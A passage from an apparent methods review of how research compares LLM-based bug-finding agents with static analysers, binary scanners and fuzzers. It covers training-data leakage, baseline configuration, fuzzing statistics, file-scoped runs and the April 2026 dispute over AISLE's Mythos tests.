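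Another approach is to compare bugs published before and after a model's training cutoff. On CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the earlier bugs and 12.5% of the later ones, and GPT-5 and o4-mini also did about equally well on both. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models, but with only 142 later bugs for GPT-4.1, the test could have missed a real effect. These runs also gave the models a description of each bug, which left less for memory to contribute. At level 0, where memory should help most, GPT-4.1 solved 5 of the 142 later bugs, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark, which is some reassurance, although five successes are very few.

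Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using recent bugs. For their second benchmark, they took 45 vulnerabilities that the public database OSV disclosed between February and April 2026. Of these, 29 had a public input that triggered the bug, and 24 reproduced reliably. All 24 became public after the training cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models in the study, so its training data should not include the official reports.

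The date limit does not cover everything:

- Older versions of the same projects may be in the training data, so a model may be familiar with the code and its past bugs.
- Developers can discuss or fix a bug in public before the database lists it.
- The reports were public by the time of the study, so an agent with web access could have found them.
- The limit works only for models with an early enough cutoff. It did not fully work for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the study's other model, and future models may train on all 24 bugs.

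Luo and colleagues argue that leakage had little effect on DeepSeek because its results closely tracked Claude's. The similarity is not conclusive, since a weaker model could match a stronger one with some help from memory. Their other benchmark uses bugs that the organisers of a US government competition planted in open-source projects. Except for nginx, the organisers released the challenges after both models' cutoffs, so Luo and colleagues describe the benchmark as uncontaminated. But nginx accounts for 14 of the 39 bugs, so this reasoning applies only to the other 25.

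The older tools can also benefit from hindsight. Someone may have written an analyser's rule after studying the bug in the benchmark, and a fuzzer's starting files may include an input that developers saved as a test after fixing that bug. A date limit is fair only if it also applies to rules and starting files. For an analyser, that means using a version and rules from before the bug became public. In the Veritas study, Infer and Semgrep found nothing, so hindsight can't have inflated their scores.

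Zheng and colleagues drew their bugs from public sources but do not list training leakage among the threats to their results. If leakage occurred, it probably helped the source-code agents more than Veritas. A model that has read about a bug can recognise the function by name in the source, but a stripped binary no longer contains that name. Codex used the same GPT-5.4 model as Veritas and could see the original names, and it found 5 of the 20 bugs. Veritas found 18, which remembering the bugs is unlikely to explain on its own.

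## Setting up static analysers, binary scanners and fuzzers as baselines

In the Veritas study, Infer, Semgrep and cwe_checker found none of the 20 bugs, and AFL++ found two. A tool may find nothing because its method cannot detect such bugs, but also because the right check is turned off, it cannot process the program, or it runs out of time. Readers need to know how the researchers set up each tool to tell these causes apart.

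### Default, tuned and favourable configurations

A default configuration is the one the tool ships with. A tuned configuration is one a skilled user could choose without knowing where the bugs are, for example by adding rules for a particular kind of program. A favourable configuration gives the tool help it would not have in ordinary use, often because that help depends on already knowing the bug.

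If Semgrep's standard rules don't cover allocation sizes, Semgrep misses the bug in `read_table` in its default configuration. A user who expects memory errors could add a general rule for `malloc` calls that omit the size of an element, which would make the run tuned. The run is favourable if a researcher writes a rule for the faulty line after reading the fix for `read_table`.

| Configuration | Question it answers | Weakness as a baseline |
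|---|---|---|
| Default | What does a user get without extra work? | It may be easy to beat |
| Tuned | What can a skilled user get? | The result depends on the researchers' skill and effort |
| Favourable | Can the tool find the bug even with help? | A success says little about ordinary use |

Tuning can matter more than the choice of tool. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021) compared eight set-ups of the fuzzer AFL and its successors. AFL with the option `-d`, which skips a stage of simple, systematic changes to each input, ranked first, above three newer fuzzers including AFL++. Anyone who compared a new fuzzer only with default AFL could therefore have claimed an improvement that users could get by adding one option.

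### Rule sets for static analysers

A static analyser reports only what its rules describe. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measured how much the choice of rules matters. It studied OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model run commands, open files and use a browser on its user's computer. The researchers could recover the vulnerable source code for 446 of OpenClaw's published security advisories.

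The researchers used two baselines: Semgrep Pro, with about 2,815 standard rules, and CodeQL, with its extended set of 104 security queries for JavaScript. They then added 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries of their own for mistakes common in this kind of program, such as building a file path from user input without checking that the path stays inside the permitted folder. They wrote these additions using 229 advisories from before April 2026, and collected the 217 later advisories only after finishing.

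| Configuration | Recall on the 229 earlier advisories | Recall on the 217 later advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep Pro with added rules | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with added queries | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The earlier advisories are a favourable test of the added rules, because the researchers had studied those bugs. The later ones test a tuned configuration, because a user could have written the same rules before anyone published the bugs. The two columns are close, so hindsight explains little of the gain. The gain may still depend partly on the habits of OpenClaw's developers, since every advisory concerns the same program.

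The gains varied by type of bug. Semgrep Pro found none of 15 flaws in how OpenClaw follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. With the added rules, it found 13. The additions helped less with incomplete blocklists, where Semgrep went from finding 2 of 16 to 6, and CodeQL from 2 to 8. A blocklist with a missing entry looks just like a complete one, so a rule has little to match.

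The recall measure is lenient for every configuration, because Zhang and colleagues scanned only the files that developers later changed to fix each bug and counted any warning in those files as a detection. A rule that fires often will therefore score well. On the full OpenClaw repository, Semgrep with the added rules produced 3,473 warnings, and only 3 of the 25 that the researchers checked were correct. However, scanning so few files may have lowered CodeQL's recall, because some of its queries follow data from file to file and cannot follow a path that starts in a file that was not scanned.

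Analysers can also run out of time. Zhang and colleagues gave each CodeQL query four hours to run on the full repository of 16,433 files. Of the 104 standard queries, 21 did not finish, including important ones for command injection and server-side request forgery. They left these out and reported 216 findings from the other 83. A two-hour limit would have given the same result, because they found that every query still running after two hours was also still running after four.

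Leaving out unfinished queries is reasonable when counting warnings, as long as readers know that 216 is a minimum. In a recall experiment, a bug that only an unfinished query could find would count as a miss, which could make the method look weak when the scan had only run out of time. The recall figures above are unaffected because no CodeQL scan in that experiment reached its one-hour limit.

### Failed builds and unsupported bug types

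Semgrep can analyse source files directly, but Infer has to run alongside the project's build. In a step called capture, Infer intercepts the compiler's commands and translates each file into a form it can analyse. If capture fails, Infer cannot analyse the code.

Guo and colleagues used Infer as a baseline for BugScope, but could evaluate it on only 22 of 40 cases. The other builds failed because the projects used GCC-specific compiler flags, custom makefiles or unusual toolchains. Infer also has no check for division by zero, which accounts for 12 of the 33 bugs used for scoring. Infer found one bug, and they reported its recall as 3.03% (1 of 33). This figure counts every failed build and unsupported bug as a miss.

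Leaving out the divisions by zero gives 1 of 21, or 4.8%. The effect of leaving out failed builds is less certain, because the published totals do not show which builds failed. The 40 cases are probably the 33 scored bugs plus the 7 that BugScope learned from. If so, between 15 and 22 of the scored bugs were in projects Infer could build, and its recall on those was between 4.5% and 6.7%. With both exclusions, the result could be anything from 1 of 21 to 1 of 3. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence of how well Infer finds supported bugs in projects it can build. In a separate test on six large projects, 6 of Infer's 27 warnings were real memory leaks, so it can find at least some bugs of a type it supports.

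Which figure to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A maintainer should count failures as misses, because a tool that cannot build the project is useless to them. A researcher who claims that a new method succeeds where Infer's analysis fails should exclude them, because Infer never analysed the code in those cases. Even when failures count as misses, their number depends partly on the effort put into setup. Someone with more experience of Infer, or another day to spend on the makefiles, might have got some of the 18 failed cases to work.

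Binary scanners need no build, but they can fail on the compiled program. In the Veritas results, cwe_checker's entries for libheif and libredwg are "N/A". Program size may explain the missing result for libredwg, which has by far the largest binaries in the benchmark. Size is a poor explanation for libheif, because cwe_checker produced results for libtiff and libsndfile, which have larger binaries.

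Excluding the three bugs in these projects changes cwe_checker's result from 0 out of 20 to 0 out of 17. Recall is zero either way, but the smaller sample supports a slightly weaker conclusion. If the bugs are independent, the 95% upper bound on true recall is about 14% with 20 bugs and about 16% with 17. The choice would matter more for a tool that found some bugs. If cwe_checker had found 5 of the 17, its recall would have been 29% without the three cases and 25% with them counted as misses.

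### Whether the zeros in the Veritas study are meaningful

A tool's false positives show that it ran. Zheng and colleagues counted all false positives, meaning reports that matched no listed bug, for seven program versions. Infer made 299, cwe_checker 93 and Semgrep 77. Infer made at least seven in every version except the libexif version, where it made none. Failed builds are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that Infer found none of the listed bugs.

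A more serious doubt is whether Infer was checking for the right type of bug. Its check for out-of-bounds accesses is off by default, and users turn it on with `--bufferoverrun`. The Veritas study does not mention this option when it describes its baselines. It describes Infer as using separation logic, which Infer uses to check for null pointers and memory leaks but not for out-of-bounds accesses. If Zheng and colleagues used the default settings, Infer did not check for the bugs in the benchmark, and its zero is no evidence about its ability to find them.

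Semgrep's zero is better evidence. Its expert rules came from a public GitHub collection that any user could download, so this is a tuned configuration. Semgrep also made unmatched reports in all seven versions. Its failure probably reflects the limit Zheng and colleagues describe, that fixed rules do not capture how a size and an index relate.

Researchers could remove most of this doubt by planting an obvious bug of the same type in each program, such as a write to index 10 of a ten-element array, and confirming that the tool reports it. If it does not, the check is probably disabled or the tool has not processed the file, and they should fix the set-up before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero bugs.

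### What a fuzzing experiment needs

With fuzzers, problems are harder to see, because a badly designed experiment still runs and still produces a number. Klees and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in all of them. They then spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time testing how much such problems matter, mainly by comparing AFL with a modified version called AFLFast. They recommend that researchers:

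- compare a new fuzzer with a sound baseline under the same conditions
- state which seeds they used, and try several sets, including an empty file
- run each fuzzer for at least 24 hours or justify a shorter time, and plot the results over time
- repeat each run and apply a statistical test to the difference
- count known bugs, because many crashing inputs can come from the same bug.

Fuzzers need repeated runs because they change their inputs at random. On `nm`, a program that lists the symbols in a binary, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast, so comparing only those two runs would have ranked the fuzzers in the wrong order.

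Those runs started from an empty file. When Klees and colleagues started both fuzzers from a small valid program instead, the medians fell to 23 and 24, and AFLFast's advantage disappeared. With a third set of seeds, the winner depended on the time limit. After 6 hours, AFLFast had a median of 4 crashes and AFL had none, but after 24 hours AFL had 14 and AFLFast had 8. Both differences were statistically significant, so a study that used only one of these time limits could have reported a clear winner.

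### Why the number of bugs found rises slowly

Some bugs are much easier to trigger than others. Klees and colleagues traced about 57,000 crashing inputs for `cxxfilt`, a program that decodes C++ names, to nine bugs. One bug accounted for more than 31,000 of the inputs and another for only two. Every run found the same three common bugs, and no run found all nine.

A simple model shows what this does to a fuzzer's progress. Suppose that a fuzzer has a constant chance of finding each bug in any given hour, and that it takes T₁ hours on average to find bug 1, T₂ hours to find bug 2, and so on. The expected number of bugs that it finds in t hours is then:

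expected bugs = (1 − e^(−t/T₁)) + (1 − e^(−t/T₂)) + …

The table applies this formula to an invented program with four bugs.

| Average time to find the bug | Chance of finding it in 8 hours | In 24 hours | In 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 hours | 55% | 91% | 100% |
| 100 hours | 8% | 21% | 51% |
| 1,000 hours | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Expected bugs found | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

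Each time the run length triples, the fuzzer finds only about half a bug more. It finds the easy bugs early and spends most of the later time searching for the hard ones.

Real fuzzers are less regular than this, because they build on the inputs they keep. When one of those inputs reaches a new part of the program, bugs that were out of reach can become easy to find. On the image converter `gif2png`, the median AFL run had found no crashes after 13 hours but 39 after 24. A curve that is flat at 8 hours may therefore still rise later.

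### How fuzzing studies have applied the standards

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 to see whether researchers had followed this advice. Most papers followed it on run time, with only 27% using runs shorter than 23 hours, but 63% used no statistical test and half did not disclose their seed files. Eight papers divided computing resources unfairly, and four of these gave the new fuzzer preprocessing time on top of the time that every fuzzer had.

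Some researchers who did use a test had too few runs for it. The usual test, Mann-Whitney, ranks all the runs together and checks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank higher. With three runs each, the two fuzzers' runs can be ordered in 20 ways, and in two of these one fuzzer takes the top three places. Even this most extreme result would happen by chance 10% of the time, so the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold. Schloegel and colleagues found that 15% of papers used this test with five runs or fewer.

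They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. In several cases, the baseline may have been at a disadvantage. For example, the FuzzJIT paper reported that its fuzzer for the compilers inside web browsers covered 16% to 33% more code than an older fuzzer, Fuzzilli. Schloegel and colleagues measured 2% to 12% less, and suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.

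Another case involved PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in more than one language. For one image library, its published files contained 58 seeds for PolyFuzz and 39 for a competing fuzzer. Before any fuzzing, PolyFuzz's seeds reached more than three times as many branches as the competitor's. PolyFuzz's developers replied that they had given every fuzzer the same seeds in the actual experiments, but they had not kept those seeds, so nobody could check their claim.

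Schloegel and colleagues recommend ten or more fuzzing runs of at least 24 hours each, and longer runs if the results are still changing at the end. They also recommend including well-maintained fuzzers such as AFL++ in the comparison.

Paaßen and colleagues tested which parts of the standard advice matter most. They ran their eight set-ups on 42 small programs, each with one known bug, using more than 280,000 hours of processor time. The number of runs changed the ranking. After 10 runs per program, AFL++ was slightly ahead of AFL and another fuzzer, FairFuzz, and all three were clearly ahead of AFLFast. After 30 runs, AFL++ had a clearer lead, and AFLFast was level with AFL and FairFuzz. The researchers conclude that anyone short of computing time should prioritise doing more runs over making each run longer.

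The choice of programs mattered too. When Paaßen and colleagues drew random subsets of their 42 programs, the rankings differed noticeably, even with subsets of 35. In some subsets of 15, the overall winner lost its lead. The Veritas benchmark has even fewer programs, so a small difference between two tools on it could easily depend on which projects the researchers happened to choose.

### The AFL++ run in the Veritas study

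| Standard | AFL++ run in the Veritas study |
|---|---|
| Sound baseline | Met: AFL++ is a strong and widely used fuzzer |
| Stated seeds | Partly met: five seeds, with no description of them |
| At least 24 hours, or a justification | Partly met: 8 hours, justified by cost |
| Repeated runs | None reported |
| Statistical test | None reported |
| Known bugs rather than crashes | Met |

The 8-hour limit is easier to defend than it first appears. Paaßen and colleagues found that 8 hours was about the minimum for a reliable comparison on their programs. Zheng and colleagues also cite the paper that introduced AFLGo, a fuzzer that targets chosen places in a program, and according to Klees and colleagues its experiments lasted 8 or 24 hours. However, the AFLGo experiments had 20 runs each. The 8-hour minimum also comes from small programs and applies to ranking fuzzers against one another. The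 Veritas study instead uses AFL++ to measure how many bugs fuzzing can find, and that number can keep rising after the ranking has settled.

The three cores make up for some of the missing time. If the three copies of AFL++ shared the useful inputs they found, each bug got 24 hours of processor time, the same as one of the single-core, 24-hour runs by Klees and colleagues. If they ran separately, the experiment was closer to three runs of 8 hours. The phrase "3 parallel cores" could mean either. Even with sharing, three cores for 8 hours may not equal one core for 24, because a fuzzer often has to find one useful input before it can build the next from it.

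The seeds may matter as much as the running time. Most of the benchmark's programs read structured files, and a fuzzer needs a seed with the right features to get far into a program's code. For example, a valid TIFF image might exercise only the most common parts of `tiffcrop`. Some programs also run certain code only when the user selects a command-line option, and AFL++ normally changes the input file but not the command line. If a bug needs an option that the researchers did not set, AFL++ will miss it however long it runs.

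The main comparison still holds, because AFL++ found 2 of the 20 bugs and Veritas found 18, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. AFL++'s rank among the baselines is much less certain. Codex found 5 bugs, and if Codex and AFL++ were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 40% of the time. Another AFL++ run with the same settings might have found one bug or four. AFL++'s 10% recall in a short run is therefore a weak estimate of what fuzzing can achieve on these bugs.

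### Whether a longer run would change the result

One reasonable objection to longer runs is that they cost more and might change little. In the four-bug model, extending a run from 8 hours to 24 adds about half a bug. AFL++ would need to find 16 more bugs to match Veritas, and nothing in the fuzzing studies suggests that extra time alone would be enough. The researchers also had to pay for several AI agents and build the benchmark by hand.

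The reply holds for the comparison with Veritas, but not for the comparison with the other baselines. Four more bugs would have put AFL++ level with RepoAudit, which came second among those baselines. The `gif2png` result also shows that a fuzzer that has found no crashes can find dozens between its 13th and 24th hours, although those crashes may come from only a few bugs.

A proper test would also need only moderate resources. Several of the 20 bugs share a program version, so only 14 versions need fuzzing. Ten 24-hour runs per version, each on three cores, would take 10,080 core-hours, or about a week on a 64-core server. That is roughly 20 times as much computing as the original experiment, but it needs little human work once the set-up exists.

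Before fuzzing, the researchers should feed each bug's published crashing input to the AFL++ build, using the same command line as in the fuzzing runs. If the program does not crash, AFL++ could not have recorded that bug, and the set-up needs fixing. They should then fuzz separately with two sets of seeds, an empty file and a published collection of ordinary valid files, which doubles the computing time. For every run, they should record when AFL++ first triggers each bug.

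The 24-hour result includes the 8-hour one, so this experiment would measure the effect of the time limit directly. If the median number of bugs rises by one or less between hour 8 and hour 24, the original limit did little harm. If it rises by several, the limit partly caused the low score, and the researchers should extend the runs until the median levels off. If the totals at hour 8 vary widely between runs, the main problem was the lack of repeated runs. A team that can run only part of this experiment should start with ten 8-hour runs, which would take about two days on the same server.

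## Searching only the files known to hold the bug

An agentic auditor costs more to run the more code the model reads, so auditing a whole project can be expensive. Researchers often save money with a file-scoped run, which confines the auditor in some way to the files that contain a known bug. In Guo and colleagues' BugScope experiment, checking 546 suspicious statements from about 30 files cost about $63 and took more than four hours. The projects in their benchmark average 81,000 lines of code, so checking every suspicious statement in those projects would have cost far more.

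The other reason is to test how well an auditor judges code separately from how well it finds the relevant code. An auditor that misses a bug in a large project may never have opened the right file, and giving it the file rules out that explanation. Zheng and colleagues gave both reasons for limiting RepoAudit to these files in the first version of the Veritas study.

### Three ways to limit a run

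Suppose a project has 200 source files, and two of them contain the following code.

```c
/* text.c */
void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src) {
    memcpy(dst, src, 80);             /* always copies 80 bytes */
}

/* header.c */
void read_header(const char *record) {
    char name[64];                    /* has room for 64 */
    copy_name(name, record);
    ...
}
```

The copy runs 16 bytes past the end of `name`. The benchmark lists the bug under `text.c` because the developers fixed it there. Researchers could use that fact in three ways.

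When only the start of the search is limited, the auditor must begin from suspicious statements in `text.c` but may follow them into any file. It finds the `memcpy` call, looks for callers of `copy_name`, opens `header.c`, sees that the buffer holds 64 bytes and reports the bug.

If the auditor may read only `text.c`, it can tell that the function copies 80 bytes, but not how large the destination is. A cautious auditor will miss the bug, while a less cautious one may get credit for reporting a possible overflow, even though it would have made the same report if the buffer had held 80 bytes.

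Researchers can **filter the reports** by letting the auditor search all 200 files as usual, then discarding every report that is not about `text.c`. This gives the auditor no help and may even lose it credit, because the researchers would discard a correct report that places the bug at the declaration of `name` in `header.c`.

| | Limited start | Limited reading | Filtered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
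| Saves money | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helps the auditor find the file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditor can learn the buffer's size | Yes | No | Yes |
| False alarms from other files | Few | None | Discarded |

An upper-bound run is supposed to show the most a tool could achieve. Starting the auditor in the files known to hold the bug comes closest to this, because it helps the auditor without taking information away. Letting it read only those files also helps, but takes away information about the rest of the code, so recall could rise or fall. Filtering its findings to those files can't raise recall.

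### Earlier uses in program repair and coding benchmarks

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem years earlier. A repair tool usually starts with a list of suspicious lines, ranked by which lines the failing tests execute, and tries changes to each line until the tests pass. Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018), in *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, examined 14 such tools whose developers had compared them by the number of bugs they fixed in Defects4J, a collection of 395 Java bugs. The tools did not all start with the same information. HDRepair's developers had told it which method contained each bug, and it fixed one bug that the usual ranking software could not locate.

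To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues built a simple repair tool called kPAR and ran it with four levels of help, for up to three hours per bug.

| What kPAR knew | Bugs fixed correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the ordinary ranking | 18 |
| The faulty file | 22 |
| The faulty method | 23 |
| The faulty lines | 36 |

The best published result among the 14 tools was 34, so a simple tool could set a record if it knew the lines.

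Knowing which file held the bug helped kPAR with four bugs. Without it, kPAR ran out of time on two of them because the faulty line was so far down the ordinary ranking. On the other two, it first tried an irrelevant line, made a change there that happened to pass the tests, and stopped. Knowing the file limited where the search started, but kPAR could still run the whole program. As expected of an upper bound, kPAR fixed every bug that it had fixed with less help, plus some more.

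*SWE-bench* (2023) made a similar setting common for language models, which in this benchmark fix problems that users reported on GitHub. In the original experiments, the models could not explore a project and had to write a fix from the text of the report and a selection of files. A keyword search called BM25 chose the files in the ordinary setting, while in the "oracle" setting the models received the files that the developers had edited to fix the problem.

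Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems with the keyword search and 4.8% with the oracle files. It solved 5.9% when the researchers also cut the oracle files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. It therefore did better with less to read, even though the researchers warned that the edited files may lack context needed to understand the program. One reason is that the keyword search, with room for 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of code, found none of the right files for almost half the problems. Models of that time also did worse as their input grew longer. In addition, the user's report already described the problem, so the model did not have to discover it.

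A model can also come to depend on the oracle setting. *SWE-bench* trained a model, SWE-Llama, on examples that contained only the files to edit. The larger version of SWE-Llama solved about 4% of problems in the oracle setting but 0.7% with the keyword search, perhaps because it had learned to edit every file it received. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, still includes oracle files alongside a keyword search.

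### What each tool could read in the BugScope study

Knowing the file raised the score in both of these precedents, but the BugScope study shows how a file-scoped run can lower it. BugScope learns from example bugs how to look for others of the same kind. It starts with statements that could be faulty, such as divisions when it is looking for division by zero. A retrieval agent then collects the code that affects each statement, and a detection agent decides whether there is a bug.

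Guo and colleagues tested BugScope on 33 known out-of-bounds accesses, divisions by zero and memory leaks. They took its starting points only from the files that contained the bugs, but let its retrieval agent fetch code from the whole project or, for very large projects, from a folder that contained the bug's full path. The other tools had different limits.

| Tool | Limit | Bugs found, of 33 | Recall | Precision |
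|---|---|---|---|---|
| BugScope | Started in the buggy file, could read the whole project | 29 | 87.9% | 86.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Examined the buggy file, with tools to search for and read other code | 14 | 42.4% | 65.4% |
| RepoAudit | Analysed only the buggy file | 14 | 42.4% | 34.9% |
| BugBot | Reviewed a simulated code change containing the buggy file | 10 | 30.3% | 71.4% |
| CodeRabbit | Same as BugBot | 6 | 18.2% | 70.0% |
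| Infer | Ran on the whole project, with reports outside the buggy file discarded | 1 | 3.0% | 12.5% |

BugBot and CodeRabbit are commercial AI code reviewers. Infer's result also reflects its many failed builds.

A single study therefore used all three kinds of limit. It restricted where BugScope and Claude Code started, which of Infer's reports counted and, it seems, what code RepoAudit could read. Guo and colleagues blame the poor results of BugBot and CodeRabbit partly on their failure to gather code from other files. Building each simulated change around one file may have made that failure more likely.

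### What happened when BugScope could read only one file

Guo and colleagues also ran BugScope without its retrieval agent, giving the detection agent only the file that contained the bug. Recall fell from 87.88% to 42.42%.

| Type of bug | Listed | Full BugScope | Buggy file only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access past the end of a buffer | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Access before the start of a buffer | 4 | 4 | 1 |
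| Allocation too small because its size overflowed | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Division after a check that still allows zero | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Division by a value set to zero | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Leak because the program skips its cleanup code | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Leak because there is no cleanup code | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 29 | 14 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to missing context. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the invented project, a function declares an array with 256 entries and passes it to a function in another file, which clears 257. Neither file alone is enough to show the bug. The losses in the table fit this explanation. BugScope lost 10 of the 12 bugs it had found in the first, second and fourth rows. Those bugs depend on the value of an offset or a divisor, which programs often compute far from where they use it. BugScope lost only 3 of 13 in the third, fifth and last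 rows, where the mistake is more likely to be visible in one place.

However, removing the retrieval agent changed two things. The detection agent lost access to other files, and it had to work through a whole file instead of the few functions that matter to each suspicious statement. Some of the lost bugs may have been visible in the file but missed among the other code. Keeping the retrieval agent but restricting it to the file would measure the effect of the reading limit alone. Some of the drop must still come from the limit, because no method can establish a bug such as the 257-entry one from one file.

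A file-scoped run therefore doesn't necessarily give an upper bound on what the auditor can find. If it prevents the auditor from reading other files, an ordinary run on the whole project might find more.

This also weakens the comparison between BugScope and RepoAudit. BugScope found 15 more bugs than RepoAudit when it could read the whole project, but with only the buggy file it found 14, the same number as RepoAudit. The equal totals are partly a coincidence, since RepoAudit found more of the leaks and fewer of the out-of-bounds bugs. Access to other files doesn't guarantee success either, since Claude Code had it and also found 14. Still, much of BugScope's lead over RepoAudit may come from the difference in what each could read.

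Guo and colleagues compared tools more fairly when they searched for new bugs in six large projects. They picked 100 random starting points for each type of bug in each project, 1,800 in all, and used the same ones for every tool. This saves money without revealing where any bug is. BugScope found 80 real bugs with 24 false alarms, and RepoAudit found 59 with 51 false alarms. All but one of the real bugs RepoAudit found were memory leaks, one of the types it was designed for. This method can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many bugs the projects contain.

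### Two descriptions of RepoAudit's run in the Veritas study

In the first version of the Veritas study, Zheng and colleagues call their RepoAudit run a "file-scoped upper-bound configuration" and say they restricted its search to files in the benchmark's "vulnerable region". In the later version, they say they limited its "reasoning space" to files containing vulnerability chains, and they describe this setting as favourable to RepoAudit, a weaker claim than calling it an upper bound. Both descriptions probably refer to the same files, those on the path from the program's input to the faulty access.

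Neither description makes clear whether RepoAudit could read code outside those files. "Search" and "reasoning space" could refer to where RepoAudit started or to everything it saw. Zheng and colleagues also write that they followed BugScope's approach, but that could mean either the limit on BugScope, which could read the whole project, or the stricter limit on RepoAudit.

The difference matters less here than in the BugScope study, because RepoAudit had every file on the path. In the invented project, it would have had both `header.c` and `text.c`, and could have found the buffer's size even under a reading limit. The list of files would also have been a clue, because it would have singled out two of the 200 files as working together. RepoAudit could still have lacked facts from other files, such as a buffer size defined as a constant in a shared header file.

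The results give some reason to think that unseen code was not RepoAudit's main problem. It found all five bugs in matio, though their paths cross three or four files. It missed both bugs in ezxml, a program with only 33 functions, where a limit on reading can't have excluded much code.

Running RepoAudit several times without the file restriction on ezxml, jhead and giflib could test the upper-bound claim. These are the three smallest projects by number of functions, and RepoAudit found none of their six bugs. If the unrestricted runs repeatedly find one of those bugs, the file-scoped run was not an upper bound. If they find none, the claim becomes more plausible, though the larger projects could still behave differently.

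### Fewer files mean fewer false positives

Limiting the files also removes most of the opportunities for false alarms. Suppose an auditor always finds the bug in the invented project and raises one false alarm for every ten files it examines. On all 200 files, it makes one correct report and about 20 false ones, so its precision is about 5%. On `text.c` alone, the same auditor usually makes only the correct report, so its precision is usually 100%.

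For this reason, the false-positive totals in the Veritas study don't show whether RepoAudit or Claude Code is more prone to false alarms in the same code. Across the seven program versions for which Zheng and colleagues counted every false positive, RepoAudit had 21 and Claude Code had 186. But RepoAudit searched only about 20 files in total and raised roughly one false alarm per file, while Claude Code could search seven whole repositories.

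Most of both tools' false reports also came from one project, giflib. Claude Code made 131 of its 186 false reports there, and RepoAudit made 13 of its 21. Without giflib, the totals are 55 and 8.

Zheng and colleagues could make a better comparison without rerunning anything by counting Claude Code's false positives only in the files that RepoAudit searched. Both tools' false positives would then come from the same code. The comparison of recall would still favour RepoAudit, because Claude Code had to divide its two hours among all the files.

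### The dispute over AISLE's tests

The central issue in a public argument about AI and security in April 2026 was how much code a test had given the models. Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious bugs in widely used software. One was CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A FreeBSD function copies a login credential from the network into a 128-byte buffer that already holds 32 bytes, without checking that the credential fits in the remaining 96.

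In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tested whether cheaper models could find the same bug. He gave eight models the faulty function on its own and told them in the prompt that it handles credentials from the network and that the length comes from the incoming packet. All eight found the bug.

This test strictly limited what the models read and also gave them hints. Fort acknowledged that it gave an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. That is reasonable here, because the function contains both the buffer and the copy, and the prompt supplied the main missing fact. Fort later ran the corrected function through seven of the models. Only GPT-OSS-120B correctly called it safe in all three runs, and four models never did. For those four, reporting a bug in the original function was weak evidence that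 they understood the bug.

The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the test under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often cited the test as evidence of much more than was claimed for it. The test had not shown that a cheap model could find these bugs when simply pointed at a large codebase.

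Fort's follow-up post, *System Over Model*, tried to answer that objection with a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. It takes one file at a time. A model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for bugs, and then reviews each suspected bug over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the repository. Fort ran six models three times each on the 1,653-line file that contained CVE-2026-4747. They detected the bug in 13 of the 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the corrected file.

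The models therefore had to search much more code than a single function, but Fort still chose the file knowing it held the bug. Fort argues that this makes no difference, because nano-analyzer scans every file independently and would reach this one anyway. That argument is sound for recall, though it wouldn't apply to an agent that picks its own files and might never open the right one.

The argument does not cover false alarms, though. Fort also ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of suspected bugs remained after the scanner's own review, and Fort examined only the 30 to 40 it ranked highest. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. None of the real ones was CVE-2026-4747, so this scan does not show whether that bug would have ranked high enough for anyone to examine it.

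Semgrep, which makes the analyser of the same name, ran its own test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave models a simple prompt to find the vulnerability, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. Each model had eight attempts. The table shows the results for the FreeBSD bug. It leaves out a fifth model, DeepSeek R1, because Semgrep's figures for it are inconsistent.

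| Model | Whole file: right function as main finding | Whole file: right function mentioned second | Function only: right function as main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one. But Semgrep reports that Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini also identified what the bug was once they had the function alone. Opus missed a subtler bug in another operating system, OpenBSD, in all eight attempts with the whole file. With the function alone, it identified at least two of the bug's three elements every time. Gemini missed that bug either way.

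Semgrep concludes that AISLE's models succeeded because their prompts described how the bug worked. That criticism partly applies to Fort's first test, where some prompts hinted at the kind of reasoning needed, but it does not apply to the second, which used the same general prompts for every file.

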